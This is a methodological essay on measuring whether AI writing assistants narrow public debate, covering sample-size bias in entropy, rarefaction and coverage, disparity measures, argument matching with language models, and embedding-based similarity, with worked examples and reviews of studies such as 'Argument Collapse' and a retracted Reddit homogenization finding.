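One of the dips in entropy in the British data falls in 1922, when Parliament held a short session on the Irish Free State and passed few acts. Boydstun and colleagues treat the dip as a real narrowing of the agenda, which it may well have been, but part of it would probably have appeared whatever the acts were about. A session that passes five acts can't have an entropy above ln 5 = 1.61, even if each act deals with a different topic, whereas the maximum for all 19 topics is ln 19 = 2.94.

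The same thing happens, less visibly, in any sample. Suppose a debate has two equally common frames, so its true H is 0.69, and a researcher codes only two texts. Half the time both texts use the same frame and H comes out as 0; otherwise it comes out as 0.69. The average is 0.35, half the true value, because no sample can give a value above 0.69 to offset the low ones. Larger samples underestimate H by less, but they still do so because chance makes the shares more uneven than they really are and rare frames may not turn up at all.

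Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, give the standard approximation for how far the measured H falls short on average:

shortfall ≈ (K − 1) / (2n)

Entropy computed from a sample of texts falls short of the true entropy by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats on average, where K is the number of frames and n is the number of texts. With 5 frames and 50 texts, the shortfall is 4/100 = 0.04 nats, which hardly matters. With 20 frames and 50 texts, it is 19/100 = 0.19 nats, which lowers the effective number of frames by 17%.

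Falling attention can therefore look like narrowing. Suppose a debate has 20 equally common frames throughout, but newspapers print 1,000 op-eds about it in the first month and 50 in the twelfth. A researcher would measure about 19.8 effective frames in the first month and 16.5 in the twelfth, and might report that the debate had narrowed by a sixth when only the number of op-eds had changed. If assistants instead make op-eds easier to write and more appear, the larger sample will raise measured entropy, which could hide a real narrowing.

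### Correcting the estimate

The simplest correction, Miller–Madow, adds (K − 1)/(2n) to H, where K is the true number of frames in the debate, including any the sample missed. It also fails when there are many categories and few observations. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the equivalent correction to mutual information, a related measure that can't be negative. The correction averaged a harmless 0.11 bits when there was plenty of data per category, but 3.7 bits when there was little, which left an average corrected value of −1.2 bits. More advanced corrections also failed on the same data, but their errors were harder to detect because they didn't produce impossible values.

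One of these, the Chao–Shen estimator, corrects for both causes of the shortfall, as *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) explains. It first estimates how much of the debate the sample has missed and reduces each observed share accordingly. It then gives extra weight to rare frames to account for equally rare ones the sample missed. Arora and colleagues compared six estimators on word frequencies and simulated data. They recommend Chao–Shen for very small samples and NSB when more data is available.

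The choice of estimator can change published results. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of whether a noun's grammatical gender is linked to the adjectives people use with it. Replacing the uncorrected estimate with NSB lowered the measured strength of the link in Spanish from 20.5% of its maximum to 10.5%. The link was weaker than it had seemed, but it remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages they tested.

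Simpson's index can be corrected exactly for sample size by calculating the chance that two different texts from the sample share a frame, instead of allowing the same text to be picked twice. *Diversity in Biology* (2019) lists this as Simpson's index without replacement. On average it equals the true Σp² at any sample size above one, so it is a useful check on H. If H falls over time but the corrected Simpson index doesn't change, either the samples have shrunk or the debate has lost only rare frames.

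### Equal samples and equal coverage

Researchers can also leave the bias in place but make it the same for both periods, a method ecologists call rarefaction. In the example with 1,000 and 50 op-eds, the researcher picks 50 at random from the 1,000, calculates the effective number of frames, repeats this many times and averages the results. Both months then have an effective number of about 16.5, and the apparent narrowing disappears. *Global News Synchrony and Diversity During the Start of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Samory and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method to compare the range of news events that media covered in 124 countries. It draws the same number of articles from each country, so that countries with more articles don't seem more diverse for that reason alone.

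Rarefaction prevents false findings of narrowing, but it can also understate real narrowing. Suppose a researcher has divided the frames finely, and the debate goes from 100 equally common subframes to 20, an 80% drop. A random sample of 50 texts will contain, on average, about 39.5 of the original 100 subframes and about 18.5 of the remaining 20, a drop of only 53%. The measured drop is smaller because 50 texts capture nearly all of the later subframes but miss most of the earlier ones.

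Comparing the debates at equal coverage avoids this. Coverage is the share of all texts in a debate that use a frame already found in the sample. If coverage is 90%, there is a 10% chance that the next text will use a new frame. In this example, the researcher would need about 229 texts from the early debate and 45 from the later one to reach 90% coverage. Those samples would contain about 90 and 18 subframes, which gives the correct drop of 80%.

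It may seem impossible to know what share of a debate a sample has missed, but frames that appear only once give a good estimate. Shimadzu (2018), in *On species richness and rarefaction*, gives the formula:

coverage ≈ 1 − (number of frames that appear once / number of texts)

If 4 frames appear only once among 50 texts, estimated coverage is about 92%. One miscoded text can add such a frame, so the estimate depends on careful coding.

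A sample can have high coverage and still miss most of the frames. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* illustrates this with a community where three species make up 50%, 30% and 15% of all individuals, and 100 others make up 0.05% each. A sample with only the three common species has 95% coverage but misses the other 100. The count of frames is therefore the least reliable of the three Hill numbers. According to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, it depends strongly on sample size, while the Shannon version depends on it moderately and the Simpson version weakly.

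Shimadzu also shows that equal-size and equal-coverage comparisons can show different trends, one flat while the other rises or falls. A study of narrowing should report both. If they differ, the researcher should say so and not pick the one that shows an effect.

### Similar frames and opposed frames

All the Hill numbers treat every pair of frames as equally different, so "AI saves writers time" and "AI saves newspapers money" count as two frames, just as "efficiency" and "authorship" do.

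In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) divides diversity into three properties. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. Twenty beetle species have more variety than ten species of insects, reptiles and mammals, but less disparity. Hill numbers combine variety and balance but leave out disparity.

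Rao's quadratic entropy includes it. The researcher gives each pair of frames a distance d between 0 and 1, based on coders' judgments or on embeddings, and calculates:

Q = Σ d_ij p_i p_j

The sum counts each pair of different frames twice, once in each order. Stirling counts each pair once, which halves the result. Q is the average distance between two texts picked at random. If every pair of different frames has a distance of 1, Q equals 1 − Σp².

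Suppose two debates each have three equally common frames. In one, the frames are authorship, efficiency and fairness to second-language writers, and every pair is 0.8 apart. In the other, they are authorship, saving time and saving money. The last two are 0.1 apart, and each is 0.8 from authorship. Both debates have 3.0 effective frames, but Q is 0.53 for the first and 0.38 for the second.

Rao's measure also depends less on how finely a codebook divides the frames. If authorship and efficiency each account for half the texts and are 0.8 apart, the effective number of frames is 2.0 and Q is 0.40. If the researcher splits efficiency equally into saving time and saving money, the effective number rises to 2.8, but Q rises only to 0.41.

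Ignoring similarity between categories can reverse the measured trend. Van Dam found that in US census data, the effective number of industries people worked in grew from 10 in 1850 to around 80 in 1960. But industries increasingly employed people in the same occupations, and a measure that accounts for this overlap declined steadily after 1900.

Q has a serious drawback for studies of narrowing, because it can rise when a frame disappears. Suppose there are three equally common frames on a line, two opposed frames 1.0 apart and a compromise halfway between them, which gives a Q of 0.44. If the compromise disappears and the other two frames take half the texts each, Q rises to 0.50, because two randomly picked texts are now further apart on average. Researchers who relied on Q alone could conclude that the debate had widened even though it had lost a frame, so they should report Q alongside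 the effective number.

Van Dam raises a different objection, that distances between pairs of frames leave out some of the overlap. Suppose three frames each come with three arguments, and any two frames share exactly one. If all three frames share the same argument, there are seven different arguments in total. If each pair shares a different one, there are only six. The distances between the frames are the same in both cases, so Q is too.

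### Variety, balance and disparity in German election news

In *Measuring Variety, Balance, and Disparity*, Färber, Schwade and Jatowt (2023) measured all three properties in coverage of Germany's 2021 federal election. For two weeks before and two weeks after the vote, they ran 179 search queries and saved the headlines that Google showed as top stories. They collected 26,582 different headlines from 916 outlets and used software to sort them into 15 topics. The calculations would be the same if the headlines were sorted by frame instead of topic.

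Variety was the number of topics in each list of up to ten headlines. It averaged 2.5 and depended heavily on the length of the list. Searches for the politician Christian Lindner almost always returned ten headlines, while searches for Dietmar Bartsch mostly returned fewer than six, so the two candidates' similar variety is hard to interpret. Färber and colleagues therefore also divided the number of topics by the number of headlines, which reversed some of the rankings. Searches for parties had the most topics per list, at 3.6, but only 0.45 per headline, while searches for policy fields had 1.6 per list and 0.89 per headline. This division overcorrects, because each additional headline is less likely than the last to bring a new topic. Rarefaction to lists of equal length would have been fairer.

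Balance, measured by normalised entropy, was 0.93 across all the results, so no topic dominated overall. Lists for individual searches, however, were often much less balanced.

For disparity, they gave each topic an embedding based on its most typical words and averaged the distances between the headlines' topics. The distances were mostly plausible. For example, news about coronavirus case numbers was only 0.13 from news about vaccination. But the topic furthest from the others was news in English, because they had trained the embeddings on German Wikipedia. A researcher who didn't check such distances could mistake a difference in language for a difference in substance.

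Their disparity score also depends on how often each topic appears. They averaged distances over pairs of headlines, and two headlines on the same topic have a distance of zero, so the score falls when a list repeats a topic. This makes it essentially Rao's quadratic entropy. To measure disparity alone, they would have had to average over the different topics in each list and ignore how often each one appeared.

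### Diversity within and between outlets

A debate can have many frames because each newspaper prints many, or because each newspaper prints a different one. Entropy separates the two. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News*, use this formula:

H of the whole debate = average H within outlets + average divergence of outlets from the whole

Larger outlets count for more in both averages. An outlet's divergence is zero if its frames have the same shares as in the whole debate, and it grows as the shares move further apart. After conversion to effective numbers, the two averages multiply instead of adding.

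Suppose four newspapers of equal size each use a single frame in all their op-eds, and no two use the same one. A year later, all four split their op-eds evenly between the same two frames.

| | Effective frames within an outlet | Effective number of distinct outlets | Effective frames in the whole debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A year later | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The debate as a whole has lost half its range, but someone who reads only one newspaper now sees two frames instead of one. That reader is better off by Porto's standard, which holds that citizens need more than one frame to judge an issue. Assistants could produce this pattern by suggesting the same two frames to every contributor. A study of a single newspaper would then report that the debate had widened. The same calculation works with individual writers in place of outlets.

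Small samples distort this split as well. Suppose 20 newspapers have identical mixes of five frames, and each prints ten op-eds. With only ten texts each, the entropy within each newspaper comes out about 0.20 nats too low, while the entropy of all 200 op-eds is only 0.01 too low. The 0.19-nat gap looks like a difference between newspapers, even though their mixes are identical. If each newspaper prints fewer op-eds as the debate ages, the newspapers will seem to diverge even when their mixes haven't changed.

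Researchers can check for this by randomly shuffling the op-eds among the newspapers and recalculating. Any difference between newspapers that remains after shuffling comes from chance. Carragher and Carley used a similar check in their study of 1,364 US news websites from 2018 to 2026, though they studied which events the sites covered, not frames. They measured how well one site's choice of events predicted another's. For sites with the same owner, the figure was about 20 times as high as when they shuffled the ownership labels. Sites that changed owners also lost editorial independence sooner than comparable sites that didn't, and quickly became more like their new owner's other sites. Mergers can therefore make outlets more alike even when assistants play no part, so a researcher who finds less diversity between outlets after 2022 needs to check who owned them.

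## Counting distinct arguments

Researchers can count distinct arguments by comparing them with each other. They extract the arguments from each text, judge whether each pair is the same, group those that match, and compare the number of groups across debates at equal sample size. Doing this by hand takes too long for all but the smallest debates, so most researchers use language models. The alternative is a codebook that lists every argument, but one for whether to print AI-written op-eds would need dozens of entries, and a new entry whenever somebody thought of another reason for or against.

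### Extracting the arguments

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, used a language model to identify the main argument of each essay, meaning the overall claim it defends. The model also listed the supporting arguments: the reasons, evidence and qualifications behind that claim. One member of the team checked 30 essays and accepted all 30 main arguments. The checker also found all 134 supporting arguments in the essays and no important omissions. People probably notice fewer omissions when they check a finished list than when they first make their own, so the extraction may be a little worse than this check suggests.

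The count also depends on how many arguments one text may contribute. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time and collected 750 answers, 80% of which compared time to a river. Counting every comparison in every answer gave an effective number of 6.2. But 132 answers offered several metaphors, and among the answers that committed to one, the effective number was only 1.9. An op-ed that mentions five arguments and defends one raises the same problem. Researchers need to decide in advance whether to count everything a text mentions or only what its author endorses.

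### Deciding whether two arguments match

Kim and colleagues used a second prompt to compare pairs of arguments and sort them under four labels. The examples here compare other arguments with "Newspapers should print AI-written op-eds if they disclose it, because readers can then judge for themselves."

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The same claim in other words | "Papers can run AI-written pieces with a label, since a label lets readers make up their own minds." |
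| Strong overlap | The same core proposal, with additions | "Papers should print them with a disclosure, and publish the prompts too." |
| Weak overlap | The same side, but a different central proposal | "Papers should print them if an editor has checked every fact." |
| Different | No shared stance | "Papers should refuse them." |

The first two labels counted as a match. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand. Their kappa was 0.80 for whether a pair matched, but only 0.61 for the exact label. The model agreed with each of them on whether a pair matched in 93% of cases, and on the exact label in 69% and 63%. Its decisions on matches are therefore about as reliable as a person's, at least for main arguments in edited essays.

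Other material is harder to match consistently. *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence* (Van der Meer, 2025) lists three collections in which people matched arguments to short summaries called key points. Their agreement was 0.82 for some arguments that the collectors had filtered for quality, and 0.35 for citizens' comments on COVID-19 policy.

If 100 op-eds contain five supporting arguments each, comparing every argument with every other takes about 125,000 comparisons. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) had 70 million claims to sort in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, so they used embeddings to find the six earlier claims most similar to each one and checked only those. They counted two claims as a match if each logically implied the other. They didn't rely on embeddings alone because "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its denial have a similarity of 0.94, where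 1 means identical. In a study of public debate, matching by embeddings alone would merge an argument with its rebuttal.

Grouping causes a further problem, because two arguments that match a third don't always match each other. "Print them, because the idea is the contributor's own" may match "Print them, because the idea is the contributor's own and an editor has checked it." That may match "Print them, because an editor has checked them", although the first and last give different reasons. In a subset of 16 debates, Kim and colleagues found that when A matched B and B matched C, A matched C only 64% of the time. A researcher who groups all arguments linked by a chain of matches will therefore count too few arguments.

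### The unique rate

One measure is the number of different arguments divided by the total number, which *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) used for key points in essays. This ratio falls as the sample grows, even if the debate stays the same. If a debate has ten equally common arguments and each essay makes one, ten essays will contain 6.5 different arguments on average, a ratio of 0.65. A hundred essays will contain all ten, a ratio of 0.10.

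Kim and colleagues avoid this with the unique rate. It is the share of arguments that would match no other argument in a sample of m:

U_m = (1/N) Σ C(N − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(N − 1, m − 1)

N is the number of arguments in the group, d is the number of others that a given argument matches, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts all the ways to pick the rest of the sample, and the numerator counts those that include no match for the given argument. Like rarefaction, this method makes groups of different sizes comparable, but it needs no random draws. It also uses only pairwise matches, so it doesn't matter that two arguments can both match a third without matching each other.

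Suppose six op-eds, each with one main argument, appear in the first month of the debate over AI-written op-eds, and the researcher chooses m = 3.

| Argument | Op-eds | Matches for each (d) | Chance of no match in a sample of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea is the contributor's own | 3 | 2 | 3/10 |
| Readers can't tell who is responsible for the piece | 2 | 1 | 6/10 |
| Detectors wrongly flag second-language writers | 1 | 0 | 10/10 |

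U_3 is (3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 1.0) / 6 = 0.52. A year later three op-eds appear, two of which make the same argument, so U_3 falls to 0.33. Without equal samples, the researcher would have seen the share of op-eds with a unique argument rise from one in six to one in three, and concluded that the debate had widened.

With m = 2, the unique rate is the chance that two different texts make different arguments, which is 1 minus the corrected Simpson index. Like 1 − Σp², it changes little when a wide debate narrows. In a large debate with K equally common arguments, U_m is about (1 − 1/K)^(m−1). At m = 5, a drop from ten arguments to five lowers U_m from 66% to 41%, but a drop from 40 to 20 lowers it only from 90% to 81%. At m = 30, the drop from 40 to 20 lowers it from 48% to 23%, so a study of a wide debate needs samples larger than a handful of essays.

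### Essays by people and by models

Kim and colleagues collected 1,039 human essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature that ended in 2018, and 448 from 61 *Boston Review* forums. In Room for Debate, several invited writers each answered a question in about 350 words. In the forums, writers reply to a lead essay in about 1,150 words. The team then had five models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Minimax, write 23,381 essays on the same questions. In some prompts they gave only the question. In others they asked for a set of essays as different from each other as possible, or supplied one human writer's main argument, background and tone.

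| Unique rate | Human essays | Model essays, question only |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Main arguments, six forums from May 2025 to February 2026 | 84.0% | 35.6% |
| Supporting arguments, *Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments, *Times*, counting only equivalent pairs as matches | 94.9% | 60.6% |
| Supporting arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

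The samples for main arguments had at most five essays. If all arguments were equally common, 65.3% would correspond to about ten arguments per debate, and 3.4% to fewer than two. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models but only two of the nine human writers argued for keeping basic hygiene and no longer pursuing total sterility. Other human writers argued, for example, that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

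The 3.4% figure exaggerates the gap because each human writer contributed one essay, while each model wrote several, from which Kim and colleagues took one representative main argument. Suppose each of five models makes the same argument in 60% of its essays and, in the rest, arguments that no other model makes. The five representative arguments would all be the same, giving a unique rate of 0%, but picking one essay at random from each model would give an average unique rate of about 42%. The published figures don't show how large this effect is in the real data.

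The result for supporting arguments is less vulnerable to this problem because the choice of representative depended on the main argument. It comes from 16 *Times* debates in which at least three people and all five models had reached the same main argument, so it measures how differently they supported that argument. The ratio of the human rate to the models' rate depends heavily on what counts as a match. It is 4.5 with the looser rule and 1.6 with the stricter one, although the gap in percentage points is about the same.

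The models' supporting arguments were also more general. One human writer cited inadequate flood-protection studies before Hurricane Sandy, while the models tended to use phrases like "research indicates" or recommend balancing several interests. This probably accounts for part of the gap, because general statements match each other more easily than specific ones.

Models and people differed much less in their positions than in their arguments. On questions with two clear sides, models supported the proposition in 56.1% of essays and opposed it in 34.5%, compared with 49.7% and 43.1% for people. Counting positions would therefore have missed most of the difference. But models took strong positions less often than people, in 63.4% of essays compared with 76.1%. Their essays were also more alike in structure, and moved directly from a supporting paragraph to a proposal more than twice as often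 as people's essays did.

### Asking models for variety

When Kim and colleagues asked models for essays that differed as much as possible, the unique rate of main arguments within each model's essays rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. DeepSeek's rate, 63%, was about the same as people's, and Gemini's was well above it. But each model wrote its whole set in one reply, so it could avoid repeating its earlier arguments. An assistant can't do this when different people each ask it for one op-ed.

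The models' varied arguments also left out many that people had made. A typical model found 50–55% of the distinct human main arguments in the *Times* debates. All five together found 73.9% there and 63.1% in the *Boston Review* forums. In the *Times* debates, the five found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made. If assistants remove arguments from a debate, they are therefore most likely to remove the rare ones, though five models asked for variety still found two thirds of them.

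Only 48–60% of the models' varied arguments in the *Times* debates matched a human writer's, and Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the added variety lies outside the range of human arguments. But most debates had only about five human writers, and a human argument matched one of the other writers' only about 35% of the time. By that standard, the models' arguments were no more unusual than another invited writer's would have been.

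Giving the model a person's main argument, background and tone helped less. When the same model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique, still less than half the human rate. So even people who give an assistant their own main argument may end up with the same supporting arguments as everyone else.

One possible cause is that developers train models on judgments of which answer is better. Kim and colleagues ran six automatic evaluators, several of them built to predict human preferences. All six favoured essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays, doing so in 59% to 75% of debates.

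### From model essays to a real debate

*Argument Collapse* compares models with people and doesn't follow any debate through time. A debate written entirely by models is also an extreme case. Suppose a debate has ten equally common arguments, and assistants write 16% of the op-eds (the share of guest pieces in which Albergotti found AI text in August 2026), always using the same one of the ten. The unique rate at m = 5 would fall from 66% to 61%, much less than the gap between 65.3% and 3.4%. The fall could be larger if people also pick up arguments from assistants and use them in op-eds they write themselves.

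The human figure of 65% is also a poor baseline for debates that nobody curates. An editor who invites five people to one debate presumably chooses people who will disagree, and may turn down anyone who would repeat another's argument. Letters to a newspaper have no such filter, so their unique rate before 2022 may have been far below 65%.

Kim and colleagues removed fast-changing debates, where a thoughtful person's answer would probably change within a year. They had a good reason, since a model whose training data ended before the events would differ from people for that reason alone. But new issues usually belong in this category, so this is the biggest gap for studying them. On issues that barely appear in their training data, models might converge even more because their answers would rely on general considerations, or less because they would have no standard answer to repeat. The closest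 evidence is from the six recent forums, where the models' unique rate was 35.6%, about twice the rate across all the forums. However, only one of the five models had training data that definitely ended before all six, and six forums are too few to explain the difference.

Kim and colleagues also turned web search off, whereas someone writing about last week's news would normally use an assistant that searches.

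### New ideas from each further essay

In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev measure how many new ideas each additional essay adds to a collection, which they call the diversity growth rate. In three preregistered studies of 2,200 college admissions essays, each additional human essay added more new ideas than one by GPT-4. The difference grew as they included more essays, and it persisted when they changed the prompts and the model's settings.

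To see why the difference would grow, suppose every essay makes one argument, drawn at random from 10 equally common arguments in one collection and from 40 in another.

| Essays read | Different arguments, collection with 10 | Different arguments, collection with 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 21.3 |

After two essays the collections look the same, but the thirtieth essay has a 5% chance of adding a new argument to the first collection and a 48% chance of adding one to the second. This chance is 1 minus the coverage of the essays already read, so the growth rate falls as coverage rises.

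The size of the effect in admissions essays probably doesn't carry over to public debates. Applicants write about their own lives, which all differ, and GPT-4 has no life to draw on, whereas everyone in a debate writes about the same subject. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A later study by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, used personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT to test whether assistants make wording more varied while making the underlying ideas more alike. It concluded that varied wording has become a weaker sign of varied ideas.

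A researcher who applies the growth rate to a debate should shuffle the texts within each period. In date order, later op-eds add fewer new arguments simply because earlier ones have already made some of the same arguments.

### Chatbots compared with web search

Wright and colleagues, in a study led from the University of Copenhagen, asked how many different claims people would meet if they got their information from a chatbot. They put 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, using 200 prompt wordings for each topic, and split the 1.7 million answers into claims. They then grouped matching claims, calculated the effective number of groups (e^H, from the previous section), and compared the results at equal coverage. They used the top 40 Google results for each topic as a baseline.

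Every model had less variety than the search results. GPT-5 came closest, with an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic against 3,110 for search, which makes it about 16% less varied. The University of Copenhagen's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly gives GPT-5's shortfall as 18.7%, which is how much more varied search was than GPT-5. The true gap is probably wider, because the search results captured a smaller share of search's full range of claims than the models' answers did of theirs.

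Variety rose with newer releases in every model family except Qwen, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains in a single generation. Letting models draw on search results also raised variety, from an average effective number of about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models had less variety than smaller ones. For five of the eight countries tested, answers on country-specific topics reflected the English Wikipedia more than the local-language one.

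The rise over time can be consistent with the near-total agreement that Kim and colleagues found among newer models, because the two studies count different things. Wright and colleagues count claims about the world, most of which nobody disputes. An assistant can mention more facts about nuclear weapons than its predecessor did and still reach the same conclusion for the same reasons. Wright and colleagues' topics were also well established, with every event older than the training data of the oldest model. The effect of search is probably their most useful result for new issues, since assistants depend on search for anything recent. The variety of assistants' answers on those issues therefore depends on what other people have already published.

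### Telling a rare argument from an error

When an argument appears only once, either only one person made it or it is the result of an error. The model may have invented it, credited a writer with a view the writer was rebutting, or worded a common argument so oddly that it wasn't matched with the others. Wright and colleagues checked the leftover claims most similar to each group and found that 13.8% of them belonged in that group. Such errors are concentrated among arguments that appear once, because a false argument would look common only if the same mistake occurred in several texts.

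An argument counts as rare if a reader can find it in the text, the author endorses it, and it still matches no other argument after a second comparison with all the others. A researcher can make this easy to check by having the model copy out the passage behind each argument. A person then needs to read only the passages for arguments that appear once, from all periods and with the dates hidden. Running the extraction twice with different prompts also helps, because the model is less likely to invent the same argument again.

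False matches have the opposite effect, because they cause rare arguments to be counted as duplicates. If a judge wrongly matches 5% of unrelated pairs, a truly unique argument in a sample of five has a 19% chance of being counted as a duplicate, because the judge compares it with four others. In a sample of 100, the judge compares it with 99 others, and the chance rises to over 99%. Measuring the unique rate in a wide debate requires a larger sample, and therefore a much more accurate judge.

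Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. When Wright and colleagues grouped claims by embedding similarity alone, only 0.4% of the leftover claims they checked belonged in a group, but the groups' coherence score fell from 4.2 to 3.5 out of 5. Van der Meer found that systems for matching arguments to key points did worse on arguments that few people make. Those systems included an early ChatGPT, and current models are probably better. But if a judge still makes more mistakes on rare arguments, those mistakes will affect the arguments that matter most for measuring narrowing.

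Discarding every argument that appears once wouldn't solve the problem, because estimated coverage is 1 minus the share of texts with a one-off argument and would always be 100%. Ecologists have the same problem, because errors in reading DNA create false species that appear once. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that rare species carry nearly all the information about the species a sample missed. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* uses a correction that estimates how many species should appear once from the numbers that appear two, three and four times, then removes the surplus at random. This could also correct a count of arguments, but it can't identify which one-off arguments are false. A researcher who wants to know which arguments a debate has lost still has to check the one-off arguments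 against the texts.

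## Measuring how far apart texts lie with embeddings

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, usually several hundred, so that texts with similar content lie close together. The language model that computes it is called an encoder. With embeddings, a researcher can measure how alike a month's op-eds are without writing a codebook or matching arguments, and six million comments take little more effort than fifty op-eds. But two texts can lie close together for reasons other than a shared argument, such as a shared topic, style or length.

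### Cosine similarity and mean pairwise similarity

Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when both point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most researchers first scale every embedding to length 1. For two such unit vectors x and y, the cosine is x·y, which means multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the products. It depends only on the distance between them:

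‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y = 2 − 2x·y, so x·y = 1 − ½‖x − y‖²

The mean pairwise similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of texts. For embeddings of unit length, it equals one minus half the mean squared distance, so when it rises, dispersion (how far apart the texts lie on average) falls.

Suppose three op-eds have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their pairwise cosines are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.96, which average 0.79. Their squared distances are 0.40, 0.80 and 0.08, which average 0.43, and 1 − 0.43/2 is also 0.79. A computer doesn't need to compare every pair, because the mean pairwise similarity of n unit vectors with sum s is (s·s − n) / (n(n − 1)), which is quick to compute even for millions of texts.

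### Centroids, the Vendi score and spectral entropy

Researchers can also measure how far each text lies from the centroid, the average of the group's embeddings. For unit vectors, the average squared distance to the centroid is (n − 1)/(2n) times the mean squared distance between pairs, so it adds no information about the group as a whole. But the individual distances show which op-eds are unusual, or whether a columnist has moved towards the centre.

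Two debates can have the same mean similarity even if one contains a wider range of views. Suppose two op-eds have a similarity of 1 if they share both position and frame, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. In one debate, half the op-eds support printing AI-written pieces on grounds of efficiency, and half oppose it on grounds of authorship. In another, all four combinations of these positions and frames are equally common. In large samples, mean similarity is 0.5 in both debates, although the second has twice as many combinations.

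The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, does distinguish them, at 2.0 for the first debate and 2.8 for the second. The researcher puts the similarities of all n texts in an n-by-n table, divides by n, and calculates the table's eigenvalues λ, which show how the variation divides among independent directions. They add up to 1, so the formula for the effective number of frames works on them too:

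Vendi score = e^(−Σ λ ln λ)

The Vendi Score of n texts is n when they are all completely different and 1 when they are identical. If two texts have a similarity of 1 when they share a frame and 0 otherwise, the score equals the effective number of frames. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* extends it to the other Hill numbers.

With real embeddings, however, the score can't be interpreted as a number of arguments, because unrelated texts rarely have a similarity of 0. If every pair among 100 comments had a similarity of 0.92, the Vendi score would be 1.9, whereas at 0.11 it would be 83. Both similarities are realistic averages for random Reddit comments, and which one results depends only on the encoder.

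Spectral entropy applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which describes how texts spread around their centroid. Zarcone, Miccichè and Sánchez (2026) used it in *Detecting Historical Turning Points in Italian Media*, a study of newspaper coverage. Because the eigenvalues are rescaled to sum to 1, the measure reflects how many directions the texts differ in but not how far they lie from the centroid. If every op-ed moved halfway to the centroid, the mean squared distance to it would fall by three quarters, but spectral entropy wouldn't change.

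Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 such measures. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in one of Stirling's three properties (variety, balance or disparity) and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Mean pairwise distance did worse than several others, and they advise against using it. Graph Entropy, which first links the texts into a network, did best overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so a change in score doesn't show which property changed.

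These tests used single sentences on different topics, so the ranking may not hold for op-eds on one issue. Mean pairwise similarity is an average over pairs, so a researcher can also split it exactly into the contributions of pairs by the same author, pairs on the same news event and so on, which helps to find out why it changed.

### The Reddit study

In August 2026, Fengming Liu of the University of Chicago reported that conservative Reddit users, but not progressive ones, had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. Liu withdrew the finding in November. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) repeats every analysis with a better measure, and *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) examines the original measure's flaw in more detail.

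The data are 6,056,593 comments that 37,231 people posted in the forums r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal from 2019 to 2025. Users label themselves, so Liu could divide each forum into left-wing and right-wing groups. In the original study, Liu sampled 1,000 comments for every group and month and calculated their mean pairwise similarity. Among right-wing users in r/AskConservatives, this similarity fell until 2022 and then stopped falling. The later values therefore lay above a straight line drawn through the earlier ones, by 0.0081 in December 2022. Liu took this as a sign that conservatives had started to write more alike.

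The result held up in an interrupted time series (which compares the trend before and after a date), in comparisons between groups, and in analyses by month, week and day. But all of these used the same similarity scores, so none could reveal a fault in the scores.

The similarity scores for right-wing users' comments in r/AskConservatives fell because the comments were getting shorter, and longer comments scored higher than shorter ones. The average comment shrank from about 109 words in 2019 to about 61 in 2022, then stayed at about that length, and the scores stopped falling too. Differences in content had little room to show, since even two unrelated comments scored about 0.92.

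### Why longer texts look more alike

Many encoders produce embeddings that point in roughly the same direction for all texts. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found this for individual words. In the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model, the average cosine between two randomly chosen words was close to 1. DeBERTa-v3, the encoder in Liu's original study, had never been trained to compare texts, and its embeddings also share a large common component.

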